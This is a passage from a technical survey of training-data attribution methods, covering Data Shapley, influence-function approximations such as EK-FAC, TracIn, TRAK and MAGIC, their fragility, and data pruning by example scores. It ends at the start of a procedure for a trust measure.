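runs with the X-ray and as many without it. If the effect is as large as the spread between seeds, eight runs on each side are enough. An effect a tenth as large takes 800 runs, and one a hundredth as large takes 80,000. Nguyen and colleagues used ten random starts, so it is no surprise that they could not distinguish most single-image effects from zero.

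Training on random subsets allows the same models to be used to estimate the influence of every example, but small influences still take many models to measure. Feldman and Zhang would have needed about a million models to estimate an influence on accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their experiment reliably finds images with large effects, but a score near zero from a few thousand models does not show that an image has no effect.

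### Data Shapley and the duplicate example

A leave-one-out effect can be misleading even without noise. Suppose a training set consists of two identical examples, and a model has a performance of 1 if trained on either or both and 0 if trained on neither. Removing one example changes nothing because its copy is still there, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, even though removing both lowers performance from 1 to 0.

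In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) value training examples with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Their method adds the examples one at a time in some order, retrains the model after each addition, and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. An example's Data Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

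The two identical examples can be ordered in only two ways. Whichever comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the full performance of 1.

Written over subsets instead of orders, the value of example *i* is

*φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)*

where *v(S)* is the performance of a model trained on *S*, the sum runs over all subsets that lack *i*, and *C(n−1, |S|)* is the number of those subsets that have the same size as *S*. The formula averages the example's contribution within each size and then gives every size equal weight. Ghorbani and Zou's case for it rests on fairness. An example that never changes performance should get zero, two examples that always contribute equally should get the same, and values for two separate performance measures should add up when the measures do. They show that any rule with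 these properties must have this form, up to a constant factor.

The copies also show why subset size matters in the other experiments. Adding one copy to a random subset helps only if the other copy is absent. If each subset holds a share *α* of the data, that happens with probability about 1 − *α*. A datamodel fitted on random halves would therefore give each copy a coefficient of about 0.5, and one fitted on 75% subsets about 0.25. With Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets, a rare image and its copy could each get a memorization score near 0.3, enough to pass their threshold, although removing either one from the full dataset would change nothing. Ilyas and colleagues found the same tendency in practice, with small subsets bringing out the joint effect of large groups and large subsets better isolating a prediction that depends on a few images.

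Because the number of possible orders grows factorially with the size of the dataset, Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders and stopped adding examples once performance came close to that of the full set. They tested the values by looking for mislabelled examples in three datasets, with a different model for each. Checking examples from the lowest value upwards found the wrong labels early in all three. Ranking by leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models it was about as good as checking at random.

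Ghorbani and Zou also assigned values to whole sources of data, the 22 British health centres that supplied patient records to UK Biobank, a medical research database. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the negative value, but they did not test it.

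### Choosing data by Shapley value

Such values can be used to choose the best data when there is room or money for only some of it. Results were mixed, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They prove that, without assumptions about how performance depends on the data, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee better than chance accuracy in picking which of two subsets gives the better model. A dataset of *n* examples has *n* Shapley values but 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, so the same values can result from very different patterns of performance across the subsets.

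In their illustration, three clients hold training data, and the test data come equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each client's data cover a different source, so any two clients together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and client 3 holds data from C. Each client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, but in the second case clients 1 and 2 together reach an accuracy of only 2/3, while clients 1 and 3 reach 1. A buyer who can afford data from only two clients cannot tell from the equal Shapley values that the choice of clients matters.

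The theorem covers every possible relation between data and performance, but real ones are more orderly. Wang and colleagues show that if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values selects exactly the clean ones. Their experiments with logistic regression are consistent with this. On clean datasets, subsets chosen by Shapley value did slightly better or worse than the average random subset. After they flipped many of the labels, the same method matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

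Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept the diagnosis and attribute the problem to how the values are added up. Their method calculates Shapley values separately for each validation example (a labelled example set aside for checking the model). For each validation example, it adds up the values of the selected training data and applies the function −exp(−*λu*) to the sum *u*. This function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so more support for an example that the model already gets right adds little. The method repeatedly selects the training example that most increases the total across validation examples.

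This separates the two worlds. In the second, clients 1 and 2 are duplicates with respect to sources A and B, so each has a value of 0.5 for each of those sources. Client 3 has a value of 1 for C. Summed by source, the values are 1, 1 and 0 for clients 1 and 2 together, and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for clients 1 and 3. Both pairs total 2, so ordinary Shapley values rank them equally. With *λ* = 1, the totals after the transformation are −1.74 for clients 1 and 2 and −1.58 for clients 1 and 3, so the method correctly ranks clients 1 and 3 higher. In the first world all pairs tie, as they should.

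The argument assumes that a training example either never hurts or never helps a given validation example, whatever other data are present. Tian and colleagues report few violations. In their main experiments, the method beat both random choice and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size. The method makes Shapley values useful for choosing data, but it gives up the single number per example that made them attractive.

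### Worst cases, cost and scale

Removing data at random almost never tests the removals that a safety engineer would worry about. Suppose a prediction depends on 20 particular training images and fails only if all of them are missing. A random half of the data leaves out all 20 about once in a million draws, so the failure would probably not occur even in 300,000 networks. A datamodel can still help identify which images to remove, because each has a small effect of its own, but confirming the guess requires retraining without them. Ilyas and colleagues did this for selected test images.

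These experiments are also modest in scale by current standards. Ilyas and colleagues could train four million networks because each was a small image classifier that took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom used the retraining test on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to check their fast method, MAGIC. They removed a random 1% of the examples at a time, and only from the data for instruction tuning, a short final stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They did not change the far larger body of text from which the model first learned language. Tian and colleagues used models as large as Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, but for language models they calculated the Shapley values with a substitute for repeated fine-tuning that takes less computation.

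For larger models, researchers mostly use gradients, which they can compute without retraining. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several gradient-based attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Researchers cannot feasibly retrain a model of that size thousands of times to check the results.

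## Estimating influence without retraining

Gradient-based methods train a model once, or a handful of times, and then calculate how its outputs would respond to different data. Most of them rest on a straight-line estimate of the model output function:

*f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)*

Here *f(1)* is the output when every data weight is 1, and the slope *∂f/∂wᵢ* is the influence function for example *i*. The predicted effect of removing a group is the negative of the sum of its members' slopes. The slopes are hard to compute, and the methods differ mainly in what they leave out to make the computation feasible.

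### Approximating the inverse Hessian

At the minimum of a convex loss, the slope is *−∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L/n*. For the pneumonia classifier, with its seven million parameters, the Hessian *H* would have 49 trillion entries and fill about 200 terabytes. Koh and Liang got around this by never writing it down. The product of *H* with a single list of numbers is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in that direction, and software can compute it for about the price of a few gradients. They needed only one such list, *s = H⁻¹∇φ*. One way to find it is to start from *s = ∇φ* and repeat

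*s ← ∇φ + s − Hs*

until *s* stops changing, at which point *Hs = ∇φ*. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and *∇φ* = 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. After that, each training example costs one gradient and one multiplication with *s*. The repetition converges very slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and it diverges where the loss curves downward. A deep network can have directions of both kinds.

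EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces *H* with something easier to invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it on language models. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, *G = JᵀH_yJ*, where *J* records how the network's outputs change with its parameters and *H_y* is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses *G* never curves downward. EK-FAC then treats each layer separately and builds its part of *G* from two small tables:

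*G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, so that G_layer⁻¹ ≈ A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹*

*A* holds average products of the layer's inputs, *S* holds average products of the gradients at its outputs, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of *G* has a trillion entries, but *A* and *S* have only a million each. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the eigenvectors of these matrices and remeasures the curvature along the directions they define. The influence estimate is then *−∇φᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L/n*, where *λ* is the damping constant. The method needs one gradient for each training and test example, but fitting the matrices takes most of the time in practice.

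### Adding up gradient products

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided curvature altogether with a method called TracIn. When stochastic gradient descent takes a step of size *η* on example *z*, the parameters move by *−η∇L(z)*. The loss on a test example *z′* therefore falls by about *η∇L(z′)·∇L(z)*. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on *z* also helped with *z′*. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used *z*:

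*TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)*

Computing this at every training step would take a lot of computation, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and sometimes only some of its layers. It requires one gradient for each training and test example at each checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The exact version also assumes that training uses one example per step and no momentum. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls these assumptions unrealistic.

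Even the exact version of TracIn does not measure a leave-one-out effect. Suppose a model has a single parameter *θ*, which starts at 0. The loss is half the squared distance between *θ* and an example's value, and the step size is 0.5. Step one uses example A, with value 1, and moves *θ* from 0 to 0.5. Step two uses example B, with value 3, and moves *θ* to 1.75. With *θ* as the measured output, the TracIn sum is 0.5 for A and 1.25 for B, which add up to the total change of 1.75. But without step one, step two would have moved *θ* from 0 to 1.5. Removing A therefore lowers the result by only 0.25, because the step on B halves any earlier shift in *θ*. TracIn divides the progress made in training among the examples, so an example can get a large share even if later steps would have made up for its absence.

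### A linear model in place of the network

*TRAK* approximates the network near its final parameters by a linear one, with the gradient of the network's output on each example serving as that example's list of features. This turns the problem into a logistic regression, for which good leave-one-out formulas exist. The gradients are still as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random table *P* that shrinks it to a few thousand numbers, *gᵢ = Pᵀ∇F(zᵢ)*, where *F* is the network's output. Such projections roughly preserve the products between gradients. The estimated contribution of example *i* to the output on *z* is

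*g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the trained network gives to example *i*'s correct label, and *λ* is an optional constant that keeps the inversion stable. An example that the network already fits with near certainty gets a score near zero. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the table to invert has 16 million entries instead of 49 trillion. TRAK averages the results over several trained networks, so *k* networks, *N* training examples and *n* test examples require *k(N + n)* gradients.

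*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses where the errors in TRAK's influence estimates come from. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but the estimates still separate highly influential examples from the rest. The projection can also add significant error, and if it keeps too few dimensions, TRAK may no longer reliably find the influential examples. These results assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, but most deep networks have more.

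### Following a change through the rest of training

To arrive at the 0.25 in the example with A and B, a method has to follow A's effect through the steps that come after it. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, each later step multiplies a small shift in the parameters by *I − ηₜHₜ*, where *Hₜ* is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. SGD-influence, a method from 2019, therefore estimates the effect of leaving *z* out of step *t* as

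*ηₜ ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)*

For A this is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25, the correct answer. Researchers call this approach unrolling. It applies even if training hasn't reached a minimum, but it requires the curvature at every step.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced a cheaper version, SOURCE. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE cuts the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as unchanging within each. The benefit is easy to see with one parameter and ordinary gradient descent. If an example's gradient is *g* and the curvature is *H*, raising the example's weight by one unit for *K* steps shifts the parameter by

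*−(g/nH) × [1 − (1 − ηH)ᴷ]*

If *ηH* is 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 after a single step, and the shift is *−ηg/n*, the kind of gradient term that TracIn adds up. After 50 steps the bracket is 0.995, and the shift is almost exactly the classical influence function, *−g/nH*. TracIn and the classical influence function are therefore roughly the short-run and long-run limits of the same formula, and SOURCE covers the cases in between. Its later segments then shrink the shift further. SOURCE needs one curvature estimate per segment instead of one per step.

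### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom dispense with these approximations. MAGIC computes the exact slopes for the training run that took place, by treating the whole run as one long calculation and differentiating it from the end back to the beginning. It starts with *Δ*, the sensitivity of the measured output to the final parameters. At each step, going backwards, it does two things:

1. It multiplies *Δ* by the effect of each data weight on that step's update, and adds the result to that example's slope.
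2. It updates *Δ* so that it describes the sensitivity to the parameters before the step.

In the example with A and B, *Δ* starts at 1. At step two, B's slope is −0.5 × (0.5 − 3) = 1.25, and *Δ* becomes 0.5. At step one, A's slope is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each slope matches the true effect of removing that example alone. If A and B are both removed, the slopes predict a final *θ* of 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25, but the true value is 0. The derivatives are exact, but linear extrapolation from them omits the interaction between the two examples.

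The procedure works with any optimizer whose updates are differentiable, including Adam, which most language models use. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and MAGIC treats these as part of the model's state and carries *Δ* back through them too.

Going backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, report that storing the necessary calculations in the most direct way would take terabytes even for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of the run at a few points and recreates the states in between by rerunning parts of the training, which works because every random choice is fixed. If the algorithm splits the run into *k* parts, each part into *k* again, and so on, a run of *T* steps requires storing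 about *k* log_k(*T*) states and takes 1 + log_k(*T*) times as much computation as training alone. For 1,024 steps and *k* = 32, that means about 64 stored states and three times the computation.

An exact slope is only useful if training is smooth, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles the effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of ordinary training runs were often infinite. They tested smoothness by training three times, once on the original data, once with a small change to it and once with twice that change, and checking whether the parameters kept moving in the same direction from one run to the next. Training was smoother with wider layers, larger batches, a smaller scale for the final outputs and a different position for one kind of layer. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. A simpler remedy is to train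 for a few hundred steps and treat the result as a fixed starting point, but then the slopes leave out the data's influence during those steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They removed a random 1% of the images, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the actual losses on 50 test images with MAGIC's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. They also tested Gemma-2B, training only a small set of added parameters on about 270,000 instruction examples. The average correlation there was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to put them on the same plot.

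Some of the gap comes from what each method is meant to predict. TRAK averages over several networks and aims to predict an average new training run, but this test compared it with one particular run. MAGIC differentiates through that run. MAGIC's accuracy declines as more data are removed and is noticeably lower at 20%. All these removals were random, so the correlations do not cover the worst case.

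### The cost of many test examples

MAGIC computes the slopes of every training example for one measured output in a single backward pass. On CIFAR-10 this takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and for a single test image TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC has to repeat the computation for each new test image, while the total for the other two hardly changes. For a thousand test images, MAGIC takes as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, which is about as many as Feldman and Zhang needed to estimate the effect of every training image on every test image by retraining.

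The amount of computation matters less when a developer cares about one number. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to record for a robot. It computes the slope of the robot's loss on a few demonstrations from the place where it will work, with respect to each training demonstration, and averages the slopes by task. People then record more demonstrations of the most useful task, and the calculation starts again, because a task becomes less useful once the robot has seen enough of it.

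Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many test examples. They arrange all the slopes in a table with one row per test example and one column per training example. MAGIC computes one row per backward pass. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted mixture of test losses returns the same mixture of rows. With 500 test images and 50 backward passes, Chen and colleagues compute 50 mixtures and approximate each row by the closest combination of them. Finding that combination requires a forward pass through training for each backward pass. A few mixtures capture most of the table if many rows resemble each other.

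They choose the mixtures in two ways. MAGE aims to make the total error in the table as small as possible, so it concentrates on test examples with large slopes. SPELL gives every test example equal importance, which suits the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On CIFAR-10, with 500 test images and 1% of the training data removed, they report:

| Method | Passes | Relative error in the table | LDS |
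|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

With 100 passes, MAGE recovers most of the table by total error but still predicts poorly for the average test image, because a few rows with large slopes dominate the total. SPELL beats the other low-compute methods on the LDS, but with a tenth of MAGIC's passes it reaches only 37% of MAGIC's score, and 39% on a language model with 92 million parameters. Someone who can run only 50 passes and has 50 important test images would do better to run MAGIC on those 50. SPELL is for cases where a rough answer about all 500 is more useful.

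The table also gives a second set of results for MAGIC, averaged over ten training runs with different seeds. MAGIC scored 0.91, a little below the original 0.96, and 0.78 with 5% of the data removed. On the language model it scored above 0.99 in both cases. Ilyas co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why unrolling methods go wrong. They divide the error into three parts:

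- The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one that produced the model.
- The straight-line approximation has an error of its own.
- Rounding and small irregularities in graphics processors change the result slightly even when someone repeats the same run.

The last part turned out to be small. The optimizer is the most important example of the first. SGD-influence assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps a running average *m* of the gradients and another, *v*, of their squares, and moves each parameter by about *ηm/√v*. Removing an example from one step changes both averages, which changes the size and direction of many later steps. AdamW-influence corrects for this by tracking the changes in the parameters and both averages together. Like SGD-influence, it requires computation proportional to the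 number of steps.

Deng and colleagues tested both formulas on models trained with AdamW at several learning rates (step sizes). The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rate for each model.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
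| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps everywhere, but the learning rate often matters more. At a high rate each step is large, so the linear approximation is less accurate, and its errors build up over the remaining steps. For examples used near the end of training, when few steps remain, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three rates that Deng and colleagues tried on the digits. Developers choose learning rates to get a good model, so they can't choose one just to make attribution work.

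Deng and colleagues derive a formula for calculating the error of each influence estimate without retraining, which could help users decide which estimates to distrust. In four tests on handwritten digits, the calculated errors had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors in the parameters. They have not tested the formula on a language model.

The correlations of 0.09 for a corrected method and 0.96 for MAGIC come from experiments that measured different things. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one training step and left it in all the others. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 500 images from the whole run and predicted the combined effect. Group size would not matter if effects simply added up, because Chen and colleagues show that the ordinary correlation over random groups would then equal the correlation over single examples. It probably matters when training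 is not smooth, because a tiny change can then grow into a difference that has little to do with the example, and that difference can hide the small effect of one example at one step. MAGIC also benefited from exact derivatives and from the smooth training routines that Ilyas and Engstrom chose. Both methods in the table descend from a version that approximates the curvature. Deng and colleagues leave MAGIC out of their analysis, so nobody has yet compared the methods on the same target.

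### Are influence functions fragile?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the inverse-Hessian formula on networks of many sizes, and the formula has been in dispute since. Its estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep or wide ones, such as the 50-layer ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the strength of regularization, the method for approximating the inverse and the choice of test examples.

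An earlier paper with a similar title, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), had raised a separate problem, that these explanations can be unstable. The formula contains the gradient at the test input, so a slight change to a test image can alter which training images appear influential. In a simple network, this gets worse as the image gets larger. Basu and colleagues were asking whether the explanation was correct even without such a change.

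Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the formula computes something other than the result of retraining. Suppose training stopped at parameters *θ₀*, not necessarily at a minimum. Now choose new parameters *θ* that minimize

*(1/n) Σ D(outputs of θ, outputs of θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²*

The middle term changes the weight of example *z*, with *ε* = −1/*n* for removal. The first term uses the Bregman divergence *D* to penalize changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and the last term penalizes changes to its parameters. For squared error, *D* is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. If *ε* is 0, the solution is *θ₀*, even if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues show that, to first order, the solution moves by *−ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀)*, which is the influence formula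 with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function.

The influence formula can be accurate and still fail to predict retraining. It estimates the proximal response, which is how the existing model would shift if it were made to fit one example worse while everything else changed as little as possible. Retraining may instead end in a different minimum of the loss. The proximal response may be good enough for a developer looking for mislabelled images, but a hospital that asks what a patient's score would have been without certain data needs to know what retraining would produce. Readers of newer papers therefore need to check which of the two the estimates were tested against. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which extends the formula to groups of examples, tests its estimates against the proximal response, so good agreement there is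 no evidence about retraining.

The tests may also be at fault. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited the earlier experiments, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption, and examined the metrics and procedures used for validation. The concern is reasonable because Nguyen and colleagues could not distinguish most single-image effects from zero, and no method's estimates can correlate well with reference values that are mostly noise.

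Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task. This needed testing because a better approximation might not help if the formula was never meant for deep networks. However, *Under the Influence* (2026) suggests that leaving out curvature is a better choice than it looks. It includes a version that only compares the directions of two gradients at the end of training.

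MAGIC's results show that, with exact derivatives and smooth training, the influence function predicts the outcome of retraining very well for small random removals. The problems that Basu and colleagues found therefore come from the approximations, from training routines that are not smooth, or from both, rather than from the use of a straight-line estimate. Their warning still applies to a large network trained in the usual way, with only an approximate Hessian available.

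### Altering an example instead of removing it

Influence estimates also cover changes to the content of a training example, such as a retouched X-ray or a corrected label. Moving the input *x* of one example slightly changes its gradient, and the parameters shift to compensate. With *∂ₓ∇L* for the rate at which the gradient changes with the input,

*Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ (∂ₓ∇L) Δx*

In the four-point regression from earlier, the gradient at the point (4, 8) changes by *2θx − y* = 4.27 per unit of *x*. Moving the point to (4.1, 8) should change the slope by −4.27 × 0.1/30 = −0.0142, and the actual change is −0.0143. The formula is exact in this model for a change of label, so it gives the correct decrease of 0.533 when the 8 is corrected to a 4. Removing the point lowers the slope by the same amount, but the estimate for removal was too small because removal also changes the curvature, which a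 new label does not.

Like the formula for removal, this one fails when the Hessian has no inverse. Wang, Wang and Ban (2025), in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, respond by tracking the whole set of best solutions instead of a single one. Their smallest example is the model *y = w₁w₂x* with the data points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every pair of parameters with *w₁w₂* = 2 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a curve. If someone alters the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6, the curve moves to *w₁w₂* = 2.5. Instead of inverting *H*, they look for all the shifts *v* that satisfy

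*Hv + (∂ₓ∇L) Δx = 0*

where the second term now averages over the altered examples. If *H* has an inverse, there is only one such *v*, the one that the influence function gives. Here there is a whole line of them. Starting from the solution (1, 2), whose loss on the altered data is 0.4, the estimated shifts bring the loss down to about 0.01.

They also prove a limit on how far the set of solutions can move for fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer receives input from every unit of the layer before. For small enough changes to the data, the distance from each new solution near the old one to some old solution is at most *κ* times the size of the change. *κ* depends on the network's parameters and data, and can be large. The result also does not determine which solution in the set a new training run would reach, so a small movement of the set does not guarantee a small change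 in a prediction.

Wang, Wang and Ban's test on a larger network was indirect. They took a trained ResNet-56 and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and altered one image in the direction that raises its loss. The loss on that image was 0.0041 with the old parameters and 0.000019 with the estimated new ones. With ten altered images, it fell from 0.0045 to 0.000062. The estimated parameters clearly fit the altered images, but the researchers did not compare them with those of a retrained network.

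REPLAY is another option, because it can differentiate a training run with respect to the pixels of the training images as easily as the weights on those images. Engstrom and colleagues changed the pixels of 1,000 random training images to test which training routines were smooth. The derivatives account for the whole run and need no inverse Hessian, but they too describe only small changes.

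## Finding the part of the training set that is enough

If most training examples have little influence on a model, it may be possible to train without them. A sufficient subset is a part of the training set on which the learning algorithm still reaches a test accuracy of at least *T*. In terms of data weights, each example in the subset has weight one and every other example has weight zero. Researchers began looking for such subsets to save computation, and they call the search data pruning or coreset selection. More recently, some have offered these subsets as evidence that a model deserves trust, because it remains accurate when trained without most of its data.

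### Scoring the examples

A training set has far too many subsets to try them all, so many methods score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones.

One score counts how many times a network forgets each example during training. A network may classify an X-ray correctly, get it wrong after later updates, and then learn it again, and each change from right to wrong is called a forgetting event. Mariya Toneva and colleagues, who proposed the score in 2019, found that they could leave rarely forgotten examples out of the training set with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

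Counting these events takes a large part of a training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score that is available after a few passes through the data. They call it EL2N, for the length (L2 norm) of the error:

*EL2N = E‖p − y‖*

Here *p* lists the probabilities the network gives to the classes, *y* has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *E* averages over networks with different random starts. If a network choosing among three classes gives 0.7 to the correct one and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others, the error has length √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37. If it gives 0.1 to the correct class and 0.8 and 0.1 to the others, the length is 1.21, so the example counts as hard and stays in the training set.

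EL2N approximates the average length of an example's loss gradient. Paul and colleagues prove that removing an example from one training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times that length. An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect at that step, but a long gradient does not guarantee a large effect, because gradients can cancel out.

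Other methods choose the subset as a whole. Coverage methods pick examples that are spread across the data. One of them, greedy k-center, starts with the image nearest the centre of its class and repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already in the subset. Herding adds whichever image brings the subset's average closest to the average of the full set. Gradient matching looks for a weighted subset whose total gradient is close to that of all the data. If four examples have gradients of 1, 1, 3 and 3, keeping one of each kind with weight 2 preserves the total of 8. The match holds only near the parameters used to compute the gradients.

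### How much of the data can go

Paul and colleagues dropped the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores and got slightly better test accuracy than with all the images. On CIFAR-100, dropping a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. Scores from one network design also worked for another, so they seem to reflect the data more than the network. An early version of their paper reported that gradient lengths were useful even before training began. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed their other results but not this one, and Paul and colleagues corrected the error, which they attributed to a software bug.

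Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers kept only a very small share of the images. They suspect that choosing only the hardest examples leaves out whole subpopulations.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, explained part of this with a linear classifier simple enough to analyse mathematically. Keeping the hard examples works best when data are plentiful, because the classifier learns the easy ones anyway, but when data are scarce it is better to keep the easy examples, which convey the rough shape of the problem. They found the same switch in a ResNet-18 trained on parts of CIFAR-10.

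The theory of Sorscher and colleagues also predicts a large saving in data. With random data, cutting the error from 3% to 2% may take ten times as many examples. If developers had an ideal score and pruned more aggressively as their datasets grew, the error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Real networks did beat the usual rate, but most of the ten scores the researchers compared did poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains, which is where the large savings would have to come from.

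At such small sizes, random selection is hard to beat. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods under one training recipe. Training on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that EL2N ranked hardest gave 15% accuracy, when guessing gives 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets of that size gave 56%. Liu and Han computed the scores after a single pass through the data, which put EL2N at a disadvantage, but scoring after 20 passes still left it 26 to 30 points behind random selection. On retinal scans with four classes, training on a random 5% came within a point of the full set's accuracy, while EL2N reached 28%.

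On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Herding beat random selection by 3.9 points when both kept 10% of the images. But random selection would match that result with about 14% of the images, and the time it takes to select images with Herding would be enough to train on 30%. Liu and Han compared the methods at 16 computing budgets, and the best was always either a form of random sampling or training on all the data. When more than half the data was kept, the choice of method made little difference.

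Someone checking how much a model depends on its data may not mind a slow search, so the budget comparison matters less to them than to a developer, but the failure of EL2N matters to both. A score for each example doesn't show which examples are needed together, which is also why choosing examples by their Shapley values can give poor subsets.

Newer methods mostly try to preserve coverage without training a network first. Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025), in *SubZeroCore*, combine coverage with the local density of the data and report clear gains over training-based methods when little data is kept. *HyperCore* (2025) addresses mislabelled data and lets the share it keeps vary by class. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) drops the common assumption that nearby points are redundant, because it can make the result worse than random. It looks for a subset whose averages are unbiased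 estimates of the full-set averages, like those of a random sample, but with less variance. Liu and Han did not test these methods, but they found nine errors in DeepCore, a software library that researchers often use for such comparisons. One error had lowered Herding's accuracy in a CIFAR-10 test from 72% to 66%, so some older rankings need rechecking.

### The Model Sureness measure

Williams and Kovalerchuk (2026), in *Quantifying AI Model Trust as a Model Sureness Measure*, use sufficient subsets to measure trust. Their procedure works with any learning algorithm:

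1. Split the data into training and test sets, usually 70% and 30%.
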